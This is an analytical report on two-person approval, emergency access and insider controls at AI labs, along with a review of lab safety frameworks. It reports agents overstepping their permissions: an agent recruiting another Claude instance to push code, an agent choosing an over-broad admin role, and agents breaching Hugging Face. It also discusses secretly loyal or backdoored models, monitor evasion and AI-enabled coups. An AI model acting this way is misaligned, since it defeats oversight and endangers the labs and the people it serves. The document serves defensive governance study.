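OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is the most detailed published account of such a system. It describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each access request to approvers chosen by policy. Employees needed approval from more than one person to reach storage containing model weights, and access to sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed it. OpenAI also required several approvals to merge code into the branch it used to deploy infrastructure.

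GPT-4 had a small part in AccessManager. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested roles that gave access to it, so that people would request something narrower than the broad roles they already knew about. The model could suggest the wrong role, but the employee still had to request it, and other people had to approve requests for sensitive roles.

OpenAI has apparently extended AccessManager instead of replacing it. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, an undated job advertisement, lists scaling "Access Manager" for both people and agents among the new manager's tasks. The manager is also supposed to make routine access automatic, make sensitive access time-limited and dependent on context, replace broad standing access, and give agents permissions for particular actions, with "no credential sharing". Because these are tasks for a new hire, they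 are probably aims rather than features of OpenAI's existing systems. In June 2026, agents used a shared credential as the starting point for taking over OpenAI's package service.

Anthropic described its own version of two-person approval in May 2025, when it introduced stronger security for its models. An employee who needs access to model weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a written justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to make a single stolen account less likely to expose the weights. It also makes monitoring easier, since fewer people have access at once. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a second employee must also approve access to "other sensitive resources", but it didn't list them and withheld some details for safety reasons.

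Anthropic doesn't promise that its security standard will stop "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That includes every employee who can submit a request under the two-party control. The control probably still stops some of them, but Anthropic evidently doesn't rely on it to do so.

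Both companies built their rules mainly to stop people from stealing weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists multi-party approval under the protection of unreleased weights, and its entry on insider threats relies on screening, training and monitoring instead. That focus on weights made sense when they were the most valuable thing at a lab and agents were weak, but it left a gap around agents' access, where the incidents of 2026 happened. Those incidents involved a connection nobody had checked, a credential that many workloads shared and an employee who started an agent on the wrong cluster. None involved a person asking to see model weights. Neither company has said whether two people must now approve an agent's access to a cluster or a shared service.

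### Collusion

Two people who collude can defeat a two-person rule, as Clark and Wilson acknowledged. They suggested choosing the participants at random, so that a dishonest employee can't know whether the other person will be an accomplice. Suppose two of a lab's 40 approvers would go along with a plot. An engineer who can choose the approver will succeed every time, but if the system chooses at random, each attempt has a 95% chance of failing and risks exposing the engineer.

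Outright conspiracy is probably rare. More likely, two colleagues get into the habit of approving each other's requests because refusing would be awkward and neither has seen it cause harm. Choosing approvers from outside the team helps with this too, but they may know less about the work and find bad requests harder to spot.

Agents can combine their permissions without conspiring. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that investigates failures in the company's software. It can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude instance over Slack on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human reviewer caught this at a later stage. Each agent stayed within its own permissions,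 but together they could do what Anthropic had meant to prevent. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundaries have to account for its access to other agents.

A two-person rule could fail in the same way if one agent could request access and another approve it. Even without malicious intent, the approving agent could grant a request it should refuse, just by being as helpful to another agent as it is to everyone else.

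### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they pay more attention when they can see a whole piece of work instead of a single command.

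Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with one asking to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

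The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer would, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

These figures make the 10% miss rate in the earlier calculation look optimistic. Reviewers like these testers miss about 86% of dangerous commands, and two of them judging independently would miss about 75%. An approver who gets three formal requests a week should do far better, because each request is unusual and comes with a reason. The experiment is more relevant to a lab that applies its two-person rule to everything.

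In February 2026, Anthropic said that its own employees' review of Claude Code's commands seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It attributed this to employees seeing commands that are nearly all harmless.

### When more guards mean less security

Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. The new guard may be an insider. Guards may also each do less because they expect the others to be watching. And managers who feel safer may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

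The argument that extra guards add insider risk applies less to a two-person rule. A new guard gets access to the site, but a new approver needs only the ability to approve or refuse other people's requests. However, if approvers can also make requests, as they probably can at most labs, each new approver is another person who could make a request and find an accomplice to approve it.

Shirking is a bigger problem, and it can make two reviewers worse than one. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of bad requests when working alone, but 25% when someone else will also check. If the two reviewers judge independently, they both miss 6.25%, which is still better than one reviewer. But if the second reviewer also accepts the first's decision without checking half the time, they both miss 15.6%, and the lab would have been safer with one reviewer who knew there was no second check. These miss rates are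 invented, but they aren't extreme compared with the results of Anthropic's experiment.

The risk of managers becoming overconfident is harder to quantify. At a lab, they may treat approval by two people as a reason to give an agent access it shouldn't have at all. Approval shows that two people found a request acceptable at the time, but it doesn't limit the damage if they were wrong. A lab that wouldn't run a model with open internet access on one person's approval should be wary of doing so because a second person has approved it.

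### Delay

The rule also takes time to follow, which may be the main reason labs don't use it more widely. OpenAI went through a careful approval process after July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. The company says meeting its new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of this was engineering work, so the approvals probably account for only part of the cost and delays.

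Reviewers also reject some legitimate requests. If two independent reviewers must both approve a request, and each wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate ones, nearly 10% of those will fail the first time. Engineers with deadlines will notice these rejections much sooner than they notice any disaster the reviews prevent.

People then look for ways around the rule. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and Anthropic found that nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These figures come from a product, not a lab's access system, but the temptation is much the same. An engineer who expects to wait two days for approval has good reason to ask for a month's access to ten systems when the task needs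 only one for an afternoon.

A lab can reduce the delay by keeping enough approvers on duty, setting a target response time and approving routine access automatically. It will also need a way to skip approval in a crisis. But it shouldn't treat silence as consent, because an agent or an impatient engineer could then get any permission by asking when no one is likely to respond.

### Whether a model can be the second reviewer

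The second reviewer can be a model, which doesn't get tired and answers within seconds. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode called auto-review, in which a second model examines any action that requires elevated permissions before the agent takes it. The reviewer can block the action or refer it to the user. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it tested from the Hugging Face attack, but nobody had switched it on.

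Anthropic's equivalent is auto mode, which its own staff use by default. In one of three incidents that Anthropic says auto mode prevented, someone inside the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier blocked this because the role was far broader than the request. A hurried human approver could miss this kind of expansion because the task sounds harmless and the excess permissions are in the details of the role.

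In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have blocked 943 (89.6%). They would have missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been completely independent. Their errors were nearly independent, as a two-person rule requires, but the tired testers added very little.

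The classifier does less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Someone approving access must likewise judge whether a person with the authority to allow something has really allowed it. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

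A persuasive agent might also talk a reviewing model into a bad decision. To prevent this, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing classifier, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. In tests, adding the explanations and the output of the agent's tools made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But without them, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it wants to delete. Human approvers might also benefit from reading the exact change before the reasons for it.

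Reviewing models can share weaknesses with the agents they review. Clinton reports that several agents, each with a narrow focus, check every code change at Anthropic, and argues that they don't share biases and blind spots. Separate instructions should stop one reviewer's distraction from affecting the rest. But if Claude wrote the change and also runs every reviewer, the author and reviewers may all be ignorant of the same thing. Ten reviewers could then be much closer to one reviewer than to ten independent ones. A lab could test this by planting bad changes and counting how often the reviewers miss the same ones. Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past new reviewers, but the company hasn't published how often the reviewers make the same mistakes.

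Anthropic already lets models replace a human approver in some of this work. Teams can approve the security review of their own project if Claude rates the launch as low-risk. New reviewing agents start by posting comments for a person to approve, and they get more authority as they prove reliable. Staff check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones, and some parts of the codebase still require human approval every time. Anthropic also uses an automated system to review changes to infrastructure code before they merge. This system could catch routine configuration changes that nobody thinks of as access requests, but not a faulty setting on a contractor's machines. The company hasn't said how many bad changes it catches.

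For low-risk changes, a model is probably a better reviewer than a distracted person. For requests involving model weights or the right to grant access, replacing one of the two people with a model would leave only one person accountable, and the model may fail in the same way as the agent asking for access. A model is more useful there as a third reviewer that can block a request but not approve it.

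A lab could also apply the two-person rule to a model's objections, by letting one person accept an objection but requiring two to overrule it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

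## Emergency access and senior staff who can override the rules

A two-person rule works only if the second person is available and the approval system is running. *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues to how Google controls access to its own systems, considers a bad update that makes the authorisation system refuse legitimate requests on a large scale. The update would lock out even the engineers who could repair it. Approval systems therefore need an emergency route that skips normal approval. Engineers often call it break-glass access, after fire alarms that people reach by breaking a pane of glass.

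Automation reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for emergency access. Beekley (2022) explains in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that automated changes to live systems are typically fast and secure but can't cover every case, especially during an incident. An engineer with direct access can handle the rest, but might make a mistake or have their account stolen. A company with no official emergency route will probably end up with an unofficial one, such as an administrator password that several engineers keep in their notes.

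### How emergency access works

The most cautious designs lock the credential away. Oracle describes one for its cloud customers in which a storage system holds an encrypted emergency key. One person has the password to the store, another has the password that decrypts the key, and a third manages the system that hosts it. All three must act together to use the key, and afterwards they replace it. This suits a key that controls a company's whole cloud account, but it would be impractical for a routine outage at night, when even one other person may be hard to find.

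Oracle also describes two lighter arrangements. The company can create an emergency identity and delete it when the event ends, or temporarily add an engineer's existing account to the administrators' group. The second option lets the company's ordinary identity system keep managing the login.

Google generally restricts emergency access to the engineers responsible for keeping a service running. For some network emergencies, they can use it only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. Barrett and colleagues advise monitoring every use closely and testing emergency access regularly to make sure it works. NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on credentials for software, recommends defining in advance what counts as an emergency, recording a reason for each use, and granting the least access for the shortest possible time. An alert should also go immediately to someone outside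 the engineer's team, who can intervene while the access is still open.

The Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process*, written by a British government engineering team, notes that the team rarely knows who should have access to another team's systems. It encourages other teams to agree on authorised people before anything goes wrong.

Emergency access is reviewed after it is used. A Google team might go through the past week's emergency uses at its weekly meeting, where teammates know the work well enough to notice someone repeatedly opening a system they don't need. Frequent use can also show that engineers lack a safer tool for a common job. But the record may show only that an engineer opened a session, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record what happens during one.

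### An outage at three in the morning

Suppose a lab's storage service fails at night and hundreds of training runs stall. An agent with read-only access finds what looks like a corrupted configuration file on 400 machines. The engineer on duty wants to let the agent rewrite the files, but the approver they page doesn't answer.

The lab could have made this situation much rarer. If it pages three approvers at once, and each has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that nobody answers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The real chance would be higher, because the same outage might take down the paging system. Still, in many emergencies nobody has to act alone. Google sometimes uses a second person's approval as its emergency route, which skips the code repository and the usual review in case either is broken.

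If nobody answers, the engineer should first ask what caused the outage. When OpenAI's agents took down its package service in July 2026, giving another agent administrator access to repair it might have helped the agents that broke it. Pausing every agent that uses the failed service is a safer first step and may end the outage.

The agent can then draft the repair while only the engineer uses emergency access. The engineer tries the change on a few machines, checks that they recover, and extends it to the rest. This is slower than letting the agent do everything, and a tired engineer may paste in commands without reading them, which gives the agent most of the access it would have had if it ran them itself. But the engineer can stop between steps, and the agent can't use the access for something else.

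Sometimes even this will be too slow, for example if the fault is spreading and destroying data. A good rule would still let the engineer act in that case.

As an exception, the lab could create a separate emergency identity for the agent that can rewrite only that one file, can't grant access to anyone else and expires within the hour. Security staff would get an alert immediately, and a second person would review the change in the morning. No emergency of this kind justifies letting one person give an agent internet access, switch off its monitoring or give it the right to grant access, because any of those could do lasting harm within an hour.

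### Why halting should take fewer people

Suppose the engineer instead notices an agent scanning machines it has no reason to touch. One person should be able to stop it alone. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time and delays the work, but the lab can usually restart the run from a saved point. Mistakenly expanding the agent's permissions is more serious because data can leave the company, and the lab can't get it back.

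Pausing can be worthwhile even when the responder thinks the alert is probably false. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* the loss from letting a real incident continue and *C* the cost of a pause, then pausing is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If a pause costs $20,000 and letting a real incident continue would cost $20 million, the responder should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real is more than one in a thousand.

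After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted rules that put the burden of proof on people who want to continue an experiment after a severe alert. Its most severe alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the run that on-call staff allowed to continue on June 27, unless they had dismissed scanning as normal for a hacking test.

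OpenAI is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. A severe alert should stop the agent if nobody responds, whereas an unanswered request for more access should leave the agent's access unchanged. It also plans a tool that would let responders halt every run of a given type across the company, which matters when hundreds of agents are working together, since stopping one would leave the others running.

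These measures depend heavily on the alerts. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. If false alarms interrupt too much work, staff will be tempted to raise the threshold for a severe alert.

A single person's power to halt an agent needs some limits. Ending a run can destroy evidence or leave a repair half finished, so a pause that cuts the agent's connections is usually better. The power also shouldn't extend to monitors and other safeguards. Although a monitor is also a program, switching it off expands what the monitored agents can do, and a malicious insider would find that very useful.

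OpenAI's restart on July 7 showed that resuming a run deserves as much scrutiny as first granting the agent access, because resuming restores that access. The table lists reasonable defaults for a sensitive run.

| Decision | People needed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Widen an agent's access | Two | Access stays as it is |
| Pause a run after a severe alert | One | The run pauses automatically |
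| Resume the run | Two, one from outside the team | The run stays paused |

OpenAI's plan to clarify who makes such decisions also covers isolating systems and notifying affected outsiders. Its technical report lists the decisions but doesn't name the person or team that will be responsible for each one. Until staff know who is responsible, a responder at night may hesitate to stop an experiment that a senior researcher cares about.

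### Could a lab's leaders misuse its models?

Senior managers usually have the final say over what counts as a severe alert and which employees the monitors cover. These decisions can matter more than any single grant of permissions.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the most extreme way to abuse that position. They argue that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, and that the leaders of AI companies are among the likeliest people to do it, along with heads of state and military officials. For company leaders, the argument runs roughly as follows:

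1. AI systems will surpass the best human experts in skills that help with seizing power, such as hacking, weapons development and political strategy.
2. A few leaders could get access to much stronger systems than anyone else has.
3. Those systems could be loyal to the leaders, openly or secretly, so the leaders would no longer need employees or soldiers who might refuse.
4. Other people could fail to notice, or notice too late to stop them.

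A few leaders could therefore seize power illegitimately, though this doesn't show that any of them would try. Davidson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how many people in such positions would want to do so.

#### Capability

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues said all this depended on AI much more advanced than what existed then. Some of their best evidence has since come from hacking. OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to gaining administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

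Davidson and colleagues answer the objection that a company's servers aren't an army by arguing that leaders could hack military robots or secretly build their own, and that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Both ways of getting robots require highly automated armed forces or factories, so the premise is much better supported for hacking than for physical force.

#### Exclusive access

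Competition is a good reason to doubt that a few people could get far ahead of everyone else. If several labs have similar models, each can help defend against the others. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise and AI speeds up its own development, but they also cite evidence against this. In one dataset, the models with the highest training costs came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty after that.

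Access could still narrow inside a single lab. A company might keep its most dangerous models from most employees while its chief executive demands unmonitored use of them to save time or reduce legal risk. Senior staff can also direct extra computing power to their own projects, which can make the same model much more capable. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The case shows that access to a very capable model can already be narrow, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's executives were keeping the model for themselves.

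#### Loyalty

Davidson and colleagues accept that AI systems won't slavishly obey leaders by default, and that there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But they worry that leaders will have ordinary business reasons to prefer obedient systems long before any of them thinks of seizing power.

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, November 2026) found that AI models mildly favoured the chief executive when they reported to him or her, without being told to. So and Imas had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut an investment, and told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. In some versions, a cut would raise profits enough to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. With the bonus at stake, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for those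 reporting to the auditor.

That difference is small enough to be due to chance. A follow-up gave a clearer result, with models responding more strongly when the bonus went to their own supervisor than to another executive. But three of the eight models did not significantly favour the chief executive's bonus, and several were older models. The So and Imas study provides reasonable evidence that a reporting line can bias advice, but almost none that a model would help with a coup.

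Refusal training should make open loyalty harder to exploit, but the helpful-only versions that labs use in research don't have this training. A leader would also have to trust the models not to pursue aims of their own. Davidson and colleagues think a coup using secretly misaligned systems might succeed until the systems took power themselves. That risk might deter a careful leader.

#### Detection

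A secretly loyal model would work for one person while appearing to serve the company. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone, but might gain them soon. Simpler backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour, are already feasible.

Such a loyalty could be hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to be secretly loyal. Auditors who could only query the models rarely detected the loyalty, although they did somewhat better when they knew whom the model served. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the planted examples. An auditor's chances therefore depend heavily on access to that data, and a lab's leaders can usually decide who gets it.

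Employees may be a better safeguard for now. A leader who wanted to tamper with a model would probably need help from several engineers, any of whom could refuse or report it. Davidson and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over AI development. If agents write and review the training code, fewer people need to know about the tampering.

#### Motive

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson disputed that such a power grab is science fiction, noting that military coups have been common where people could get away with them. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies. They were also largely the work of soldiers and politicians, so they are weak evidence about company executives. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup of any kind at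 about 10% over the next 30 years. This is a judgement, since there are no past cases to calculate a rate from.

The argument is more convincing about access and detection than about the final seizure of a country. Its practical advice doesn't depend on accepting the whole argument, because a chief executive with an unmonitored agent could also hide a safety problem, spy on staff or make an expensive mistake.

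Davidson and colleagues want security that holds against "even the most senior insiders". No one, including executives, could use models without guardrails except through systems that log their activity or with several people's permission. Different teams would control different stages of training. Staff would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, store it in several places and regularly check for tampering.

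A determined leader might remove these measures, but Davidson and colleagues argue that many people would abuse power only if an easy opportunity came along, and that removing an established safeguard takes effort and attracts attention. A court could also demand the logs, which gives an executive a respectable reason to ask for an exemption from logging.

### Who can refuse the chief executive

An approver may find it hard to refuse a manager, or anyone who asks in person. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer such cases to a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. Neither works when the request comes from the chief executive, because the investigators also work for the chief executive. An effective check has to come from people the chief executive can't easily fire.

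OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't meet that test. Its members, safety leaders from across the company, assess models and safeguards and make recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. In the company's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the group has no say over individual grants of access. It might well advise against giving a whole class of agents internet access, but leadership could presumably overrule it.

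The Safety and Security Committee is more independent because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The same report says the committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices, and again mentions no role in individual grants. A committee of directors couldn't review thousands of requests, but it could insist on approving any exemption from monitoring for senior executives. Those exemptions should be rare enough for directors to consider one at a time.

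Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company could elect some of its directors. This gives the trustees influence over who runs the company, but it is a very indirect way to stop a single grant of access. Charnock and colleagues name the Trust and OpenAI's committee as bodies that could receive serious or unresolved concerns from outside evaluators who work inside a lab. The trustees would then hear about a dangerous pattern of access, but probably after the access had begun. The chief executives of both companies have committed to hosting such evaluators.

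Stix and colleagues propose that labs set tiers of access to their most advanced internal systems, based on what each person needs, and that a dedicated board and team oversee internal deployment and enforce the tiers. Such a team could refuse an individual request, but whether it could refuse the chief executive would depend on who appoints and can remove its members.

Employees who report concerns are the last resort when these checks fail. Davidson and colleagues call for secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. They also suggest that AI systems alert independent outsiders if someone asks them for help with a coup. However, a leader who controls a model's training or instructions might be able to remove that behaviour.

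California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection can help an employee report a grant of access, but it doesn't let them block it. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who notices that an executive's agents no longer appear in the monitoring logs may not be covered, and exempting those agents from monitoring may not break any law.

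## What lab frameworks and laws require

Whether such an exemption breaks a rule depends largely on what the lab has promised in writing. Most of the largest AI labs publish a safety framework, a document describing how they test models for dangerous abilities and what precautions they take if they find any. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and California now requires the largest developers to have one and follow it.

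The frameworks contain a good deal about insiders and access but very little about who may expand an agent's permissions and affordances, partly because people use the word "access" for three different things.

### Weights, safeguards and agents

Someone with access to a model's weights can copy them and run the model elsewhere, without any of the safeguards the lab built around it. Access to a version with reduced safeguards lets someone get answers that the public version would refuse, but not copy the model. An agent's own access is what the model can reach and change, such as a code repository or the internet.

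A person can have one of these without the others. The contractors who took an API key at Anthropic could use a model without its biological-weapons classifiers, but they never reached the weights and, as far as anyone has reported, gave the model no new tools. The employee whose sub-agents deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster didn't need the weights either, because the harm came from what the agents could do on the cluster. A company that tests a model's hacking ability typically gets a version with reduced safeguards and decides what the model can reach, while the weights stay at the lab.

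In a lab's documents, "access controls" can mean controls on users rather than limits on agents. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists "access controls" among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons, where the term refers to vetting users who are exempt from the classifiers. The report separately covers weight security and the monitoring of Claude Code inside the company.

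### RAND's levels and the theft of weights

Much of the language about insiders comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a lab could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers insiders and cybercrime groups. Level 4 covers the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable ones.

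Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels as goals. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as METR quotes it, recommends level 2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. The company says the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also mention level 4, and the coding company Magic bases its security measures on RAND's report.

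RAND's scale measures how hard a model's weights are to steal, and some of the same defences contain agents. A network that blocks outgoing traffic to protect the weights will also keep an agent off the internet, and an engineer who loses standing access can't pass it on to an agent. But an agent can delete jobs, merge bad code or switch off a monitor without sending anything outside the lab's network. A lab could therefore score well on RAND's scale and still give its agents far too much access to its internal systems.

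METR's comparison of twelve frameworks offers a rough test of whether labs wrote their insider controls mainly to protect weights. All twelve cover safeguards on deployed models, and all but the South Korean company Naver's cover weight security. METR sorts the frameworks' contents into nine common elements, and the access that labs give their own agents isn't one of them. These categories may be a little out of date, because METR first drew up the comparison in 2024, when agents did much less of the labs' work. But METR apparently saw no reason to add a category for agents' access when it updated the document in December 2025.

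Anthropic's security standard doesn't promise to stop "sophisticated" insiders, and its definition of them also depends on access to the weights. An engineer who can edit the network policy but can't access the weights therefore counts as a basic insider, even though that engineer could connect thousands of agents to the internet. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy's versions.

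Some controls are broader. According to METR, the AI company Cohere applies role-based and temporary access across its whole environment, which would also limit an agent running on an employee's credentials. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its security team to review infrastructure changes, which could catch a new network connection, but the plan mentioned multi-person approval only for access to weights. Most of these insider controls were evidently designed to prevent theft, and they limit the expansion of an agent's access only where they happen to cover that too.

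### What Anthropic has committed to

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8. One passage, close to what Davidson and colleagues wanted, recommends controls or monitoring that would stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around an internal usage policy. It also recommends that labs take account of internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products.

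However, this is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. It applies once models can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, but the recommendation still doesn't bind it. The recommendation would come much closer to binding the company if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, which is unlikely while several labs are close together in capability.

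Anthropic's next strongest promises are the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October (Anthropic, 2026). The company's policy describes these goals as targets against which the company will publicly grade itself, not as hard commitments. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. These records might show who had expanded an agent's access, but only after it happened.

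The firm commitments are mostly about reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and must follow the precautions it describes there or report noteworthy departures from them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and any deployment plans that follow from it. At least 200 employees must get an unredacted copy. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the main procedures.

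Suppose an engineer at Anthropic wants to open a permanent internet connection for a group of research agents. The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depend mainly on what models can do, so the request wouldn't cross any of them if the agents kept running on the same model. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves certain decisions to develop or deploy models, but this is a new permission for a model already in use. If the last Risk Report described the agents' network as closed, Anthropic would have to keep it closed or disclose the change, generally in its next report, which could be six months away. The yearly outside review would cover whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether opening the connection was a good idea. Anthropic's internal security rules may well require someone's approval, but the public policy doesn't name that person.

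The policy is more relevant when Anthropic starts using a new model internally, which can also expand what its agents can reach. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a goal under which the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before staff finish auditing the model's alignment. Anthropic then had to complete the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time. Temporary permission is convenient for researchers, but it lets agents use a new model when the company knows least about it. Anthropic retired the goal in October while reconsidering its alignment goals in general, so it is unclear whether this arrangement continues.

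The policy gives some power to people other than the chief executive. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive. It also doesn't let any of these people block an individual grant of access, though a trustee who learned of a worrying pattern could have it investigated.

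In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewrite that introduced this structure, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomes the new reports but warns that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". GovAI also thinks a company should be honest about its constraints instead of leaving promises in place that it won't follow. That is fair, though an honest recommendation gives an employee much less to cite than a promise does. Self-reporting has at least produced some unwelcome news. The Next Web notes that in its August report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

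### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for security controls during development once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. METR lists access management and auditing among the headings for these controls. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the threats that the framework covers. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI treats a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards as a research topic for now, with no threshold that would trigger new precautions. This leaves a gap for internal agents, because an agent that sabotages a monitor expands its own access.

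Google DeepMind comes closer to treating agents as a separate problem. Version 3.0 of its framework describes two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which the company calls illustrative. At the lower level, a model understands its situation and can act secretly well enough that, without further precautions, the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. At the higher level, even monitoring the model's written reasoning may not be enough. In September 2025, the company said it would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are advanced at AI research. Such a review could examine what the agents can access, but one review of a whole deployment won't catch each permission added later.

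Meta's framework restricts who can use a model more than which tools the model can use. Only a core research team can access a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts can access a critical-risk one. This helps by reducing the number of people who can start agents, but any of them could still run the model in a misconfigured sandbox, which is reportedly how one of Meta's models reached the internet in 2026.

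xAI's framework sets a numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model. METR quotes its requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Half is a generous allowance. Even a much stricter limit would measure how a model behaves in a test, without settling what an agent may touch or who may let it.

These descriptions of the four frameworks largely reflect the versions in use in December 2025. Companies revise their frameworks often, and Google DeepMind has since issued a newer version. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed the most about how they control access in practice, both in their frameworks and in other documents.

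| Kind of access | Who approves it | What the company records | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| To model weights | A second employee at Anthropic; several approvers at OpenAI | A written reason for each request at Anthropic | Outside security testers, in Anthropic's 2024 plan |
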